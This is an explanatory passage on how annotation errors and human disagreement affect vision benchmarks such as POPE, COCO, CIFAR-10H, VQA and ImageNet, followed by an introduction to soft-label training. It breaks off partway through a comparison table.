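The main score is F1. Let C be the number of correct "yes" answers, H the number of wrong "yes" answers (hallucinations, according to the labels) and M the number of wrong "no" answers (misses). Then

F1 = 2C / (2C + H + M)

Correct "no" answers do not enter the formula.

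### How COCO's annotators decided what was there

POPE treats an object without a label as absent, so it depends on COCO's annotators having found everything. Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014) describe how they tried to ensure this in *Microsoft COCO*. Eight crowd workers looked at each image and went through groups of categories such as animals and vehicles. For each category they found, they dragged an icon onto one example. A category counted as present if any one of the eight marked it. Other workers then located and outlined the individual objects, and the worker drawing an outline could report that the object was not there.

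Lin and colleagues calculated that if each worker has at least an even chance of marking an object, all eight will miss it at most 0.5⁸, or 0.4%, of the time. This calculation excludes objects that are harder to notice, which matter most here. If each worker has a 10% chance of noticing an object, all eight will miss it 0.9⁸, or 43%, of the time. A single worker's mark is enough to count an object as present, so lookalikes can also get in. If each worker has a 10% chance of mistaking parsley for broccoli, at least one of the eight will do so 57% of the time, and the error stays unless someone catches it later. Only one worker outlined each object, and the three to five who checked the outline judged how well it fit.

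Some disagreement would remain under any rule. Seven of the researchers who created COCO labeled a sample of images and often disagreed about which objects were present, partly because they understood the categories differently.

### What RePOPE found

For *RePOPE*, two people looked at all 500 images again and agreed on an answer to each question: "yes" if the object is visible, "no" if it is not, or "ambiguous" if it is unclear whether the object counts.

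| POPE's answer | Version | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | All (same questions) | 76.9% | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| No | Random | 98.4% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| No | Popular | 93.0% | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| No | Adversarial | 90.5% | 2.2% | 7.3% |
| No | Average | 94.0% | 1.7% | 4.3% |

Most of the wrong "yes" answers came from lookalikes or related objects. COCO's annotators had labeled a scooter as a motorcycle, a mouse and keyboard as a laptop, parsley on a plate as broccoli, and a kite carried over someone's shoulder as an umbrella. The wrong "no" answers came from objects that are easy to overlook. Annotators had missed people in the background or behind glass, chairs partly hidden by a tennis player, and a thin strip of carrot visible in a bowl of coleslaw. The ambiguous cases depend on definitions, such as whether a teddy bear counts as a bear, a motorcycle as a bicycle, or an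 airport vehicle as a car. COCO's labels are inconsistent on these, even though "teddy bear" and "motorcycle" are separate categories.

The error rate among "no" answers depends on which absent objects POPE asks about, because an annotator can only overlook something that is there. Suppose a category really appears in a share b of images of a certain kind, and annotators miss it in a share m of those. Ignoring false labels, the chance that an unlabeled object is in fact present is

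bm / (bm + 1 − b)

With m at 5%, this is 0.3% for an object that appears in one image in 20 and 2.6% for one that appears in 35 out of 100. These inputs are invented, but they show that equally careful annotators could produce both the random version's error rate and the popular version's. A randomly chosen object, such as a giraffe in a kitchen, is rarely in the image. The popular version probably has slightly more outright errors than the adversarial one because people are by far the most common objects in COCO, so the popular version includes a question about a person for nearly every image where no person is labeled. When ambiguous answers are included, the adversarial version has the highest rate, at 9.5%.

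The two labelers recorded only their joint decision. Discussion can improve such decisions, as it did for Vasudevan's panel on ImageNet, but we don't know how often the two would have agreed if they had worked separately. We therefore can't calculate a kappa for RePOPE or use agreement to set an upper limit on its accuracy. Given how often COCO's authors disagreed, a different pair would probably have moved a fair number of answers between "wrong" and "ambiguous".

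### How the corrections reorder the models

Neuhaus and Hein scored 17 models on the original answers and on the corrected ones, leaving out the ambiguous questions. InternVL2.5-26B fell from first place to tenth, and Ovis2-4B rose from third to first. The counts below are averages over the three versions:

| | InternVL2.5-26B, POPE | InternVL2.5-26B, RePOPE | Ovis2-4B, POPE | Ovis2-4B, RePOPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
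| Correct "yes" (C) | 1,402 | 1,168 | 1,294 | 1,124 |
| Wrong "yes" (H) | 217 | 215 | 86 | 84 |
| Wrong "no" (M) | 98 | 12 | 206 | 56 |
| F1 | 90.1% | 91.3% | 89.9% | 94.2% |
| Rank | 1 | 10 | 3 | 1 |

(The F1 scores are also averages over the versions, so putting the average counts into the formula gives slightly different results.)

InternVL2.5-26B answers "yes" more readily than Ovis2-4B. By POPE's labels, it hallucinated 131 more objects but missed 108 fewer, so the two models made nearly the same number of errors. But at least 150 of Ovis2-4B's 206 misses were on questions where the label was wrong or debatable, such as parsley labeled "broccoli". POPE therefore penalized the more cautious model for many "no" answers that were correct or defensible. With those labels corrected, InternVL2.5-26B still hallucinates 131 more objects but misses only 44 fewer.

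The original ranking was fragile, since only 0.2 points separated first place from third. On plain accuracy, Ovis2-4B already led InternVL2.5-26B before the correction, 90.3% to 89.5%.

The number of hallucinations barely changes on average because two large corrections mostly cancel out. When a "yes" label is corrected to "no", every model that agreed with it gains a hallucination. Correcting wrong "no" labels offsets this, but the random version has few of them, so InternVL2.5-26B's hallucinations rise from 60 to 111 and Ovis2-4B's from 24 to 49. COCO's labeling errors had therefore hidden about half of the hallucinations that the corrected test detects in these models.

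In the adversarial version, the opposite error, a wrong "no" label, matters more. If a POPE question is about a carrot in the picture of coleslaw, a model that spots the strip of carrot and answers "yes" is marked as hallucinating, while a model that overlooks it is marked correct. After relabeling, InternVL2.5-26B's hallucinations in this version fall from 361 to 317, even though correcting the "yes" labels, which are the same in every version, must have added at least 51. The relabelers must therefore have considered at least 95 of the original 361 answers correct or debatable. Training a model on labels like these would teach it to deny that half-hidden objects are present.

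### Audits of boxes and outlines

COCO also records where each object is, and other researchers have audited those labels. Their results help to show whether RePOPE's errors are peculiar to its 500 images, but they count individual objects, whereas RePOPE checks whether an image contains any object of a given kind. If annotators outlined three carrots in a pile of forty, they missed 37 objects, but the labels still give the right answer to "Is there a carrot?"

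Gupta, Dollár and Girshick (2019), in *LVIS*, relabeled COCO's photographs with more than 1,000 categories. To test whether their procedure was repeatable, they put 5,000 images through most of it twice and matched the outlines from the two runs. On average, matched outlines shared 85% of the area they covered together. When the researchers scored one run against the other as if it were a model's output, the average F1 was 0.87, and about 75% of the combinations of image and category matched perfectly. These are good results for locating and outlining objects, but they are weak evidence of agreement about which objects are present. Both runs started from the same list of categories that annotators had already spotted in each image, so the test could not detect disagreement about categories missing from that list.

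LVIS has a better way of establishing that an object is absent than POPE, which treats every category without a label as absent. For each category, the LVIS team picked images at random and asked up to five annotators whether the category appeared. If any annotator said it did, the team did not use the image as an example of absence. LVIS scores models on a category only in images where annotators have checked for it.

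Singh, Yadav and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Object Detectors with COCO* (2024), corrected COCO's outlines and released the result as COCO-ReM. They used software to redraw the outlines in the validation set, imported missing objects from LVIS, and checked everything by eye. The number of outlined objects rose from 36,781 to 40,689. They also found 410 pairs of nearly identical outlines, often around a single object with two names. Some armchairs were labeled both "chair" and "couch", some calves both "cow" and "sheep", and some duffel bags both "suitcase" and "backpack". In POPE, "yes" would count as correct for either name. Singh and colleagues kept the label they thought most accurate, which for armchairs was "chair".

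Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, relabeled COCO's 5,000 validation images and three other datasets. Three annotators in turn searched each image for each category, and each could see what the previous ones had marked. Others drew boxes, and at least 11 people then voted on what each box contained. Experts checked samples of both the old and the new labels:

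| | Original COCO | New labels |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled objects | 36,781 | 51,487 |
| Visible objects without a label | 13.1% | 6.1% |
| Labels with clearly the wrong class | 3.9% (± 2.5) | 4.4% (± 2.7) |

The new labels miss half as many objects, but the names they give are no more accurate. The last row is based on about 200 objects from each set. The experts found six clear errors in the original labels and seven in the new ones, too few to rule out a modest difference in either direction.

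Omissions are thus more common than wrong names among individual objects, while RePOPE found far more wrong "yes" answers than wrong "no" answers. The two results are compatible. The 13.1% is a share of objects that are present, while RePOPE's 1.7% is a share of objects labeled absent in POPE, nearly all of which are absent. Wrong names are also rare among boxes partly because about 30% of COCO's boxes contain people, who are seldom mistaken for anything else. POPE includes at most one question per category for each image, so a group of correctly labeled people counts no more than a single object of another category.

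Much of the 40% increase in labeled objects comes from piles and crowds. COCO's annotators outlined the first 10 to 15 objects of a kind and covered the rest with a single "crowd" region, while Penquitt's annotators boxed every one. The number of labeled carrots rose from 371 to 2,039, and the number of labeled books from 1,161 to 3,218. By the broadest count, 16,219 objects had no box in the original, but only 2,685 of them are at least 40 pixels high and have a probability of at least 80% for the chosen class. The figures in the table are also not fully consistent. If COCO's labels missed 13.1% of objects, there should be about 42,000 in total, well short of 51,487. The experts may have treated piles differently, or their sample of 600 images may have contained few of them.

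The new annotators also missed objects. The team reviewed 3,057 boxes that appeared only in the original labels and accepted 2,037 as valid. It then restored the valid boxes for which a majority of five more annotators agreed on the class, which reduced the share of missing objects from 6.1% to 3.6%.

Penquitt and colleagues also ran an experiment on whether suggestions steer auditors, a question the ImageNet audits left open. In the main task, annotators saw a proposed class for each box. For a sample of objects, the team also collected votes without a proposal. For kitchen objects, the proposed class received 90% of the votes on average when annotators saw it as a suggestion and 73% when they did not. For people, it received 88% either way. Suggestions therefore have a large effect on easily confused objects, such as cups and bowls, and almost none on obvious ones. The team adjusted the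 votes statistically to compensate, which lowered the kitchen figure from 90% to 81%.

These corrections can raise or lower models' scores. Singh and colleagues tested 50 object detectors on COCO-ReM, their corrected version of COCO, and all scored higher, though the ranking changed. Penquitt and colleagues tested six detectors on their 2026 COCO labels, and all scored lower, with little change in the ranking. COCO-ReM mostly sharpened outlines, which helped models that draw precise ones, while the 2026 labels added thousands of small objects that detectors miss.

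Researchers still build hallucination tests from labels they assume are complete. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) uses POPE and adds 9,000 questions based on Pascal VOC, a dataset it describes as having reliable annotations. Penquitt's experts found that Pascal VOC's labels miss 18.6% of visible objects, a higher share than COCO's. Its class names are more reliable, with one clear error in 200. The "yes" answers to the new questions are therefore probably more accurate than POPE's, but the "no" answers need checking.

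### Categories that nobody defined

An auditor can settle whether there is a carrot in the coleslaw by pointing to it, but not whether a teddy bear counts as a bear, because that depends on how the category is defined. COCO's builders avoided some of these problems by leaving categories out. They dropped "mirror", "window", "door" and "street sign" as ambiguous, and "desk" because people confused it with "dining table". Penquitt and colleagues could find no explicit labeling policy for the remaining 80 categories, so they wrote their own after studying the existing labels. Their corrections reduced the number of televisions from 288 to 172 and hot dogs from 127 to 54. It is hard to believe that more than half of the original hot dog labels were mistakes, so some of these "corrections" may simply reflect the new policy.

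Ma, Ushiku and Sagara had to settle many borderline cases when they relabeled five COCO categories for *The Effect of Improving Annotation Quality on Object Detection Datasets* (2022). They defined a chair as a piece of furniture with a back that seats one person. A single-seat sofa is a chair under this definition, but a stool, a wheelchair and an auditorium seat are not. After the relabeling, nearly 2,000 of about 80,000 images no longer had labels for any of the five categories. The team counted people in reflections and posters as people in COCO but not in a second dataset, Google's Open Images. The same annotation company, working carefully, would therefore give opposite answers to "Is there a person in the image?" for a photograph of a poster showing a person, depending on which dataset the photograph came from. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that there is no gold standard for such rules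 and say they aimed for consistency.

Without a written rule, even one person may label the same object differently at different times. *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset* (2016) reports that the dataset's only annotator labeled 61 images again after six months. The differences included large vehicles labeled "car" one time and "truck" the other.

RePOPE found more ambiguous cases than plain errors among POPE's "yes" answers, so the total error rate depends more on the rules for what counts as an object than on how well the labelers saw. The share of wrong "yes" answers is 9.3% if every debatable object counts as present and 23.1% if none does. For example, whether the teddy bear is an error depends on how "bear" is defined.

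## What many people say about the same image

One annotator's label for a teddy bear does not show whether other people would choose the same word. Researchers have therefore collected many answers about the same images, in one case about 50 per image. They have also compared trained people's answers with reference answers, and varied the task to see whether the answers change. On tiny pictures with ten possible names, two people agree at least nine times in ten. With open questions or 1,000 possible names, the answers depend heavily on what people know and how researchers ask the question.

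### Fifty votes per picture

*Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) introduced CIFAR-10H, a collection of 511,400 human answers about the 10,000 test images in the CIFAR-10 dataset. The images show airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks, with 1,000 of each. Workers on Mechanical Turk first had to pass a practice round of 60 images. For each picture, they clicked one of the ten names, which appeared around it in shuffled order, with no time limit. Each of the 2,571 participants classified 200 images. The researchers dropped 14 people who failed too many checks with obvious pictures, which left about 51 answers per image.

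The task is hard mainly because the pictures are only 32 pixels square, enlarged to 160. Peterson's team saw this as an advantage, because people rarely make mistakes on sharp pictures of clearly different things, so their answers would hardly vary. CIFAR-10H therefore probably overstates how much people disagree about ordinary photographs of cats and trucks.

*Capturing human categorization of natural images at scale* (Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) reports that the average participant gave the official label 95% of the time, and the least accurate did so 71% of the time. Results varied far more between images than between people, with the share of votes for the official label ranging from 9% to 100%.

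These figures also imply that two people chosen at random agree on at least 0.95², or 90%, of the images, because they agree whenever both give the official label.

The disagreement is very unevenly spread. Peterson and colleagues found that most of the uncertainty lies in about 30% of the images. If nearly all the wrong answers fell on those, people would be wrong about 17% of the time there and almost never elsewhere. If all the images were equally hard, each would get two or three wrong answers out of 51, only 7% would have none, and a wrong majority would practically never occur. Guo found that the most common human answer differs from the official label for 0.8% of the images, or about 80. Careless clicking cannot explain these. Something about each picture led many people to choose the same answer over the official label, although the votes don't show whether the people or the label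 are wrong.

Votes also don't show how sure each person was. In *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022) describe an image that everyone considers 51% likely to be one thing and 49% likely to be another. Everyone votes for the first, so the image looks unambiguous. They therefore asked 248 people to name the most likely label and, optionally, a second, to give a probability for each, and to mark any labels that were definitely wrong. Limiting people to two named labels loses little, since about 77% of CIFAR-10H images received votes for at most two labels.

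The study covered 1,000 images, with about six people for each, and 886 of the images were among those that had most divided the CIFAR-10H voters. The more the earlier voters had split over an image, the more the new participants tended to spread their probabilities, with a correlation of 0.6 between the two measures of spread. That is quite high for different people, a different form and only about six answers per image, so it is good evidence that some images reliably divide people.

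### Ten answers to an open question

In visual question answering, people read a question about an image and type an answer instead of choosing from a list of names. VQA v2, a standard dataset of this kind, has ten answers for each question. *Why Does a Visual Question Have Different Answers?* (Bhattacharya, Li and Gurari, 2019) cites earlier research in which people gave different answers to more than half of nearly 500,000 such questions.

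Open questions do produce more disagreement than CIFAR-10H, but the difference is smaller than it looks from the raw figures, because one stray answer in ten is enough to make a question count as divided. If ten people each independently give the usual answer 95% of the time, all ten will give it on only about 60% of questions (0.95¹⁰). By the same standard, up to 40% of the CIFAR-10 images would count as divided.

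Open questions differ from other tasks in why people disagree. Bhattacharya's team took 44,955 questions whose ten answers did not all match letter for letter. About a third came from VQA v2, where crowd workers had written questions about COCO photographs to stump a "smart robot". The rest came from VizWiz, a collection of photographs that blind people took with their phones and questions about them, such as whether the milk has expired. Five new workers looked at each question and its ten answers, then ticked any of nine reasons that explained the differences.

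At least two of the five workers ticked ambiguity as a reason for the differing answers to 81% of the questions. When asked where the baby elephants are, for example, people answered "right", "on the grass" and "next to mom and dad", all of which can be true. By the same threshold, synonyms (such as "round" and "circular") and different levels of detail ("plane" and "Boeing") each applied to roughly 70%. Most questions had three reasons. Poor image quality applied to 24% of the blind users' questions and 3% of those from VQA v2, while difficulty applied to 3% and 12% respectively.

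The workers attributed answers to spam, meaning an inadequate reply to a simple question, in only about 1% of the questions. Bhattacharya and colleagues conclude that better spam detection would help much less than clearer questions and merged synonyms. That seems right for these data, but the 1% doesn't measure how often people made mistakes. The list of reasons had no entry for an honest mistake, so a worker who noticed that someone had mistaken a horse for a cow would have had to call it spam, difficulty or something else. The team also excluded questions with ten identical answers, so the workers never saw questions that all ten people got wrong in the same way.

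*VQA Therapy* (2023) studies the same disagreements by recording which part of the image each answer refers to. This can show whether two different answers describe the same object or different objects. Guo uses a simpler test and calls an official answer disputed if fewer than half of the ten people gave it. A model marked wrong on a disputed question may have given the same answer as several of the ten people.

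### Trained people and a thousand categories

In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) tested how accurate people can become with serious preparation. Five of the researchers practiced on ImageNet images, with immediate feedback on difficult groups such as terriers and monkeys, and wrote a guide to telling similar categories apart. Each then labeled the same 2,000 images, choosing from all 1,000 categories. Half the images came from ImageNet's validation set and half from ImageNet-V2. The labelers could consult the guide and 100 sample pictures per category, and they took a median of 26 seconds per image. An answer counted as correct if it matched any of the categories accepted for that image.

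| Labeler | All validation images | Without dogs | Objects only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 91.9% | 94.2% | 97.0% |
| B | 94.7% | 96.9% | 98.3% |
| C | 96.2% | 98.4% | 99.1% |
| D | 95.7% | 97.3% | 98.8% |
| E | 97.3% | 98.7% | 98.8% |

Dog breeds make up 118 of the 1,000 categories, and the sample contained equal numbers from each category. The figures therefore imply that the labelers were right on only about 75% to 87% of the dogs. Each person's overall score on ImageNet-V2 was within a point of their score on the validation set, so the scores are fairly stable measures of each labeler's ability.

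Practice probably matters a good deal. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reports an earlier test that allowed up to five guesses per image. A person who had trained on 500 images had an error rate of 5.1%, and one who had trained on 100 had an error rate of 12.0%. Each level of training had only one person, so the difference could also be due to talent or patience.

The labelers in Shankar's study were also less accurate on the images that took them longer. They were right 97.6% to 99.5% of the time on the roughly three quarters of validation images that took them a median of a minute or less. On the slower images, they were right only about 74% to 90% of the time, a range calculated by subtraction. The time someone takes to label an image is thus an easily collected sign of doubt, and a dataset that stores only the final answer loses it.

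The people being tested helped decide which answers were accepted. Labelers A, B and C had drawn up the original lists, but then did not look at the images for six months. After the test, all five labelers reviewed the lists because some human answers had never been checked. To limit bias, the team hid from the reviewers which answers were their own and mixed in answers from models. D and E had never seen the images before the test and still scored 95.7% and 97.3%, so memory is unlikely to explain the high scores. However, the review would not have caught a misconception that all five shared.

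All five labelers got the same ten images wrong. Nine showed dogs and one showed a monkey. If the labelers' mistakes on dogs had been independent, there would have been only about a 5% chance of all five missing even one of the roughly 236 dog images. Some of those nine photographs may be much harder than the rest. Training raises accuracy, but it can also give people who train together the same mistakes. These five had trained together and used the same guide, so one misleading entry could have led all of them to the same wrong answer.

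### What expertise can settle

Properly checking judges' answers requires a source of truth other than the image itself. ImageNet's dog labels come close because they derive from descriptions on the photo-sharing site Flickr, often written by the dog's owner, who can know the breed from papers or parentage. Even so, Shankar's team needed a dog-show judge with 20 years of experience to check particularly hard cases, and they note that some mixed-breed dogs may be impossible to identify from pictures alone.

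Expertise helps most when the right name depends on a detail that other people don't know to look for. In an extreme case, an expert relabeled images of the weasel family and found that only 73 of 200 labels were right. Bird labels are much more accurate. Shankar and colleagues cite Van Horn and colleagues (2015), who worked with ornithologists at Cornell and estimated that at least 4% of ImageNet's bird images are mislabeled. The value of an expert therefore varies greatly between groups of categories, which an average over a whole dataset doesn't show.

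Knowledge also changes how people judge images they have already seen. In the review after the test, the labelers changed the existing labels on 239 of the 2,000 images. Shankar and colleagues attributed these changes to what the labelers had learned about fine distinctions during training. The earlier decisions had been made by three careful people who had plenty of experience with ImageNet and had done a good deal of research.

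Experts still disagree when their field has not settled the categories. Many entomologists class tiger beetles as a subfamily of ground beetles, but others do not, and ImageNet has separate categories for the two. Someone who accepts the first view can correctly call a tiger beetle by both names. Other images don't contain enough evidence for even an expert to decide. One ImageNet photograph labeled "lakeshore" could equally well show a seashore, because nothing in the scene shows whether the water is a lake or the sea.

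### Confirming a label or choosing one

People give different answers about the same image when the task changes. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* measured this on 10,000 validation images, ten from each category. The researchers combined each image's official label with the top predictions of ten models, which gave about 14 possible labels per image. In the first task, annotators saw a category name and a grid of images and selected every image that contained an object from that category, much as ImageNet's original workers had done.

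For nearly 40% of the images, annotators confirmed another label at least as often as the official one. For more than 70%, they confirmed another label at least half as often as the official one. Some of the extra labels were correct because the image showed several objects. But even when annotators saw only one object in an image, they often confirmed as many as ten different categories for it.

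New annotators then saw each image's most frequently confirmed labels side by side, usually fewer than five, and chose one for each distinct object, as instructed. They accepted far fewer labels. The one-label rule made part of this drop inevitable, but the comparison still shows that many of the earlier confirmations meant little more than "that could be right". Annotators accepted some pairs of labels together, such as "rifle" and "assault rifle".

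Annotators who are asked to confirm a label can agree closely and still be wrong. For example, nine in ten might confirm that a purebred dog is one breed of terrier, and nine in ten might also confirm that it is another. A purebred dog belongs to only one breed, so at least one majority is wrong. Researchers who asked only one of the questions would not see the conflict.

Even when annotators chose from a list, the label they picked for the main object matched ImageNet's on only about 80% of images. Many of these mismatches aren't mistakes. The team found 2,156 images with several objects, and on 650 of them most annotators chose a different main object from the one ImageNet labeled. The 80% therefore measures agreement with ImageNet's choice of object as well as skill at naming it, so we can't compare it directly with the 92% to 97% that Shankar's labelers achieved when any accepted object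 counted as correct.

### How long people look

Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023), in *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, varied how long people could look at an image. They started with 5,000 images of household objects, half from ImageNet and half from ObjectNet, a collection of photographs that people took in their own homes. Those people presumably knew what they were photographing, so ObjectNet's labels are a better independent record of what the images contain than most. The researchers cropped each image around the object and showed it for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 milliseconds or for 10 seconds. A patterned image followed immediately to interrupt further processing of the picture. Participants then picked one of 50 names for the object, with no time limit.

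The team tested 2,647 online workers. Seven people saw each image at each duration, and nobody saw the same image twice. After removing faulty images, the team had 200,382 answers about 4,771 images. It also tested 12 people in a laboratory on 200 of the images.

With 10 seconds to look, the laboratory participants were right almost 100% of the time, even on the hardest images. Online workers were about 10 percentage points less accurate, probably because they were more distracted, the researchers think. If so, most of the online errors at that duration came from working conditions rather than the pictures. The team had chosen the 50 categories to be as dissimilar as possible, and cropping had removed the clutter, so the experiment shows only that attentive people can nearly always name a familiar object when they know where to look and the answer choices include no similar names.

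At short durations, accuracy fell steeply on some images and hardly at all on others. The images people needed longer to recognize tended to show unusual examples of an object, sometimes partly hidden or badly lit. Equipment also affected accuracy. At 17 milliseconds, people in the laboratory were only half as accurate as people online. High-speed camera recordings suggested that many home monitors had kept the image visible for about twice as long as intended.

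Many annotators work fast, though few work with images that vanish after a quarter of a second. The crowd workers in one of the ImageNet audits spent about five seconds per image, including time to read the options. Mayo and colleagues warn that any quick procedure based on consensus will tend to exclude hard images. ImageNet's builders kept only images that received a convincing majority of votes, which removed many that people would have disagreed about. People therefore probably agree more about images in the finished dataset than about photographs in general.

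### Four forms for the same judgment

The wording and layout of a rating form can also change the answers. Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, using images that four AI models had generated from about 2,000 prompts. They collected more than 100,000 ratings of how well the images matched their prompts, using four different forms. On one form, people gave the whole image a single score on a scale. On another they rated the prompt word by word, and on a third they answered questions about separate parts of the prompt. On the fourth they saw images from two models side by side and judged which was the better match.

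Half of the prompts came from existing datasets. The researchers produced the other half mostly with a language model, to test particular skills such as counting or color. The table gives average agreement for each form, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement:

| Form | Prompts from existing datasets | Prompts for particular skills |
|---|---|---|
| Word by word | 0.76 | 0.69 |
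| Questions about parts | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| One overall score | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Side by side | 0.45 | 0.49 |

People agree more when the form breaks the judgment into small pieces. An overall score leaves each person to decide how much a missing hat matters compared with a wrong color. The side-by-side form has the same problem, and two images can also be equally good or bad in different ways. Low agreement on that form therefore doesn't prove that people saw the images less accurately.

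Wiles and colleagues also looked for prompts that were hard to judge on any form. Some required specific knowledge, such as what a bottle of Irn-Bru (a Scottish soft drink) looks like, and others were subjective, such as "a futuristic sculpture". The team then selected 1,256 prompts on which people agreed well across the three single-image forms. Limiting the side-by-side comparison to these prompts raised agreement only from 0.45 to 0.47 for the existing prompts and from 0.49 to 0.54 for the others. This suggests that the disagreement comes mainly from comparing images or from pairs that are close to a tie.

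On the same selected prompts, ratings from the single-image forms predicted the majority's side-by-side choice only about 70% of the time. Some of the wrong predictions must come from noise in the side-by-side choices. But the forms also ranked the models differently. On the prompts from existing datasets, Imagen had the lowest average of the four models both word by word and on the overall score, yet it came second on the questions about parts. A developer who used only one form could easily draw the wrong conclusion about which model follows its prompts best.

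Breaking a judgment into parts can also introduce errors. For one prompt that specified no cars, the automatically written questions asked whether there *were* cars. People who scored the images as a whole gave three of the four full marks, but the same three images scored only 0.5 on the questions. The annotators may well have answered correctly and in perfect agreement, but because the question was wrong, their answers carried the mistake into the scores.

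### Disagreement from the image and from the procedure

A vote share estimates the probability that another person from the same pool, given the same instructions, will give that answer. When people are evenly divided on an image, the standard error of the share falls from 16 percentage points with ten votes to 7 points with 51. The ten answers per image in VQA v2 can therefore show that people are divided but give only a rough idea of the split, while the about 51 per image in CIFAR-10H measure it reasonably well.

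How much of the disagreement comes from the image depends on the task. In CIFAR-10H most of it comes from the images, because it is concentrated in a minority of them and a different group of people, using a different form, had trouble with many of the same ones. In Mayo's experiment with household objects, it came largely from the procedure, because most of the errors that online workers made with 10 seconds to look disappeared in a quiet room. On open questions, much of it comes from the wording of the question and from counting synonyms as different answers.

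We can't tell from these findings what percentage of the disagreement comes from the images and what percentage from the procedure, because the two interact. Cutting the viewing time does little harm on easy images but a lot on hard ones. A hurried procedure therefore produces disagreement on the same images each time, which makes the images look like the cause. Researchers can separate the two only by showing the same images under different conditions, as Mayo's team did. Collecting another 50 votes under the old conditions would only reproduce the same pattern.

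None of these procedures reveals errors that the voters share, because a vote share is calculated without the correct answer. Guo's 80 images stand out only because the official label differs from the most common vote. If the label and the voters are wrong in the same way, the image counts as a clear case. Shankar's team could identify the nine dogs that all five labelers got wrong only because the accepted answers did not come from their votes.

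## Training on the spread of human answers

A dataset that stores only majority answers records a 26–25 vote the same way as a unanimous one. In soft-label training, researchers keep the split and train a model to reproduce it. On small pictures and handwritten digits, the gain in accuracy over majority labels has ranged from nothing to about seven percentage points. The effect on confidence is larger, since models trained this way have low confidence on many of the images that people are unsure about. Softening labels by a fixed rule also makes models less overconfident, so some of the benefit doesn't require human answers. A model trained on people's answers also learns the errors those people share.

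### How the training works

Suppose ten people look at a photograph, and six say "wolf" and four say "husky". The hard label is "wolf". The soft label is 0.6 for wolf and 0.4 for husky. An image classifier also produces a probability for each category, and training adjusts the classifier to reduce its loss, a number that measures how badly its probabilities fit the label. The usual loss is cross-entropy:

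L = −Σ p(c) log q(c)

Here p(c) is the label's probability for category c, q(c) is the model's, and the sum runs over all categories. With a hard label only one term is left, so the loss depends only on the probability the model gives to "wolf". The two kinds of label rank a confident model and a doubtful one in opposite orders:

| | Model 95% sure of "wolf" | Model 60% sure of "wolf" |
|---|---|---|
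| Hard label | −log 0.95 = 0.05 | −log 0.6 = 0.51 |
| Soft label | −0.6 log 0.95 − 0.4 log 0.05 = 1.23 | −0.6 log 0.6 − 0.4 log 0.4 = 0.67 |

Nearly all of the 1.23 comes from the four husky votes, to which the confident model gave a probability of only 5%.

At each step, training changes the model's internal score for a category in proportion to p(c) − q(c), the label's probability for that category minus the model's. For the confident model and the hard label, the difference for "wolf" is 1 − 0.95 = 0.05, so training makes the model even more confident. With the soft label, the difference is 0.6 − 0.95 = −0.35, so training makes it less confident. The soft label stops changing the scores only when the model's probabilities equal the vote shares.

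Even then the loss is 0.67, because the votes are divided. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the amount by which a model's loss exceeds this minimum. It is 0.56 for the confident model and 0 for the doubtful one. Several experiments below use it to measure how closely a model matches human answers.

The soft-label loss equals the average of the losses on the ten individual votes, so a developer can train on one vote drawn at random each time the image comes up, instead of the vote shares. Peterson and colleagues tried this with CIFAR-10H, their collection of about 51 votes on each of 10,000 tiny pictures. The resulting models matched human answers about as well as models trained on the vote shares.

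### Three ways to build a soft label

The simplest method is to count votes. The probability of a category is the number of people who chose it divided by the number who answered. This works with any number of voters, but a single vote gives a hard label, and six votes give only a rough estimate, with a standard error of about 20 percentage points if people are evenly divided.

The second method is to ask each person for probabilities and average them, as Collins and colleagues did with about six people per image. If someone gave "truck" 70% and "automobile" 20%, the researchers spread the other 10% over the categories that person had not ruled out. Even one person can provide a soft label this way. But each answer took a median of 32 seconds, compared with 1.8 seconds for a CIFAR-10H vote on the same images. Six people therefore spent about 192 seconds on an image, roughly twice the 92 seconds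 that 51 voters spent. The method is worth the extra time mainly when suitable people are scarce, as in medicine.

People are also poor at expressing their uncertainty as numbers. So in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) had annotators answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten digits. In one version of their labels, "unsure" counts half as much as "yes", so someone who answers "yes" to 7 and "unsure" to 1 gives two thirds of their vote to 7 and one third to 1.

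The third method weights people by their estimated reliability. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed it for medical records, where nobody knew the true answers. Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, set out the model in current terms. Each image has one true category k, which occurs at a rate d(k). Each annotator m has a table of error rates, in which A(m, j, k) is the probability that m answers j when the truth is k. The model assumes that, once the truth is fixed, annotators' errors are independent, so their probabilities multiply:

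P(truth is k, given the answers) ∝ d(k) × A(1, j₁, k) × A(2, j₂, k) × …

where j₁ is the first annotator's answer, and so on. The EM algorithm (expectation–maximization) finds the unknown rates by going back and forth. It can start from the vote shares as a first guess at the truth. It estimates each person's error rates by comparing their answers with that guess, uses the formula to improve the guess, and repeats until the numbers settle.

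If wolves and huskies are equally common and each annotator is right 80% of the time, each wolf vote multiplies the odds of "wolf" by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each husky vote divides them by 4. The earlier ten votes, six for wolf and four for husky, then give odds of 4⁶/4⁴ = 16 to 1, or a 94% probability of "wolf". With 30 wolf votes and 20 husky votes, the odds would be about a million to one, although the vote share would still be 60%. If instead the six wolf voters are right only 60% of the time and the four husky voters 90%, the probability of "husky" is 99.8%.

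A probability of 0.6 therefore means something different under each method:

| Method | People per image | Meaning of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Counting votes | About 51 in CIFAR-10H | 60% of people chose this answer |
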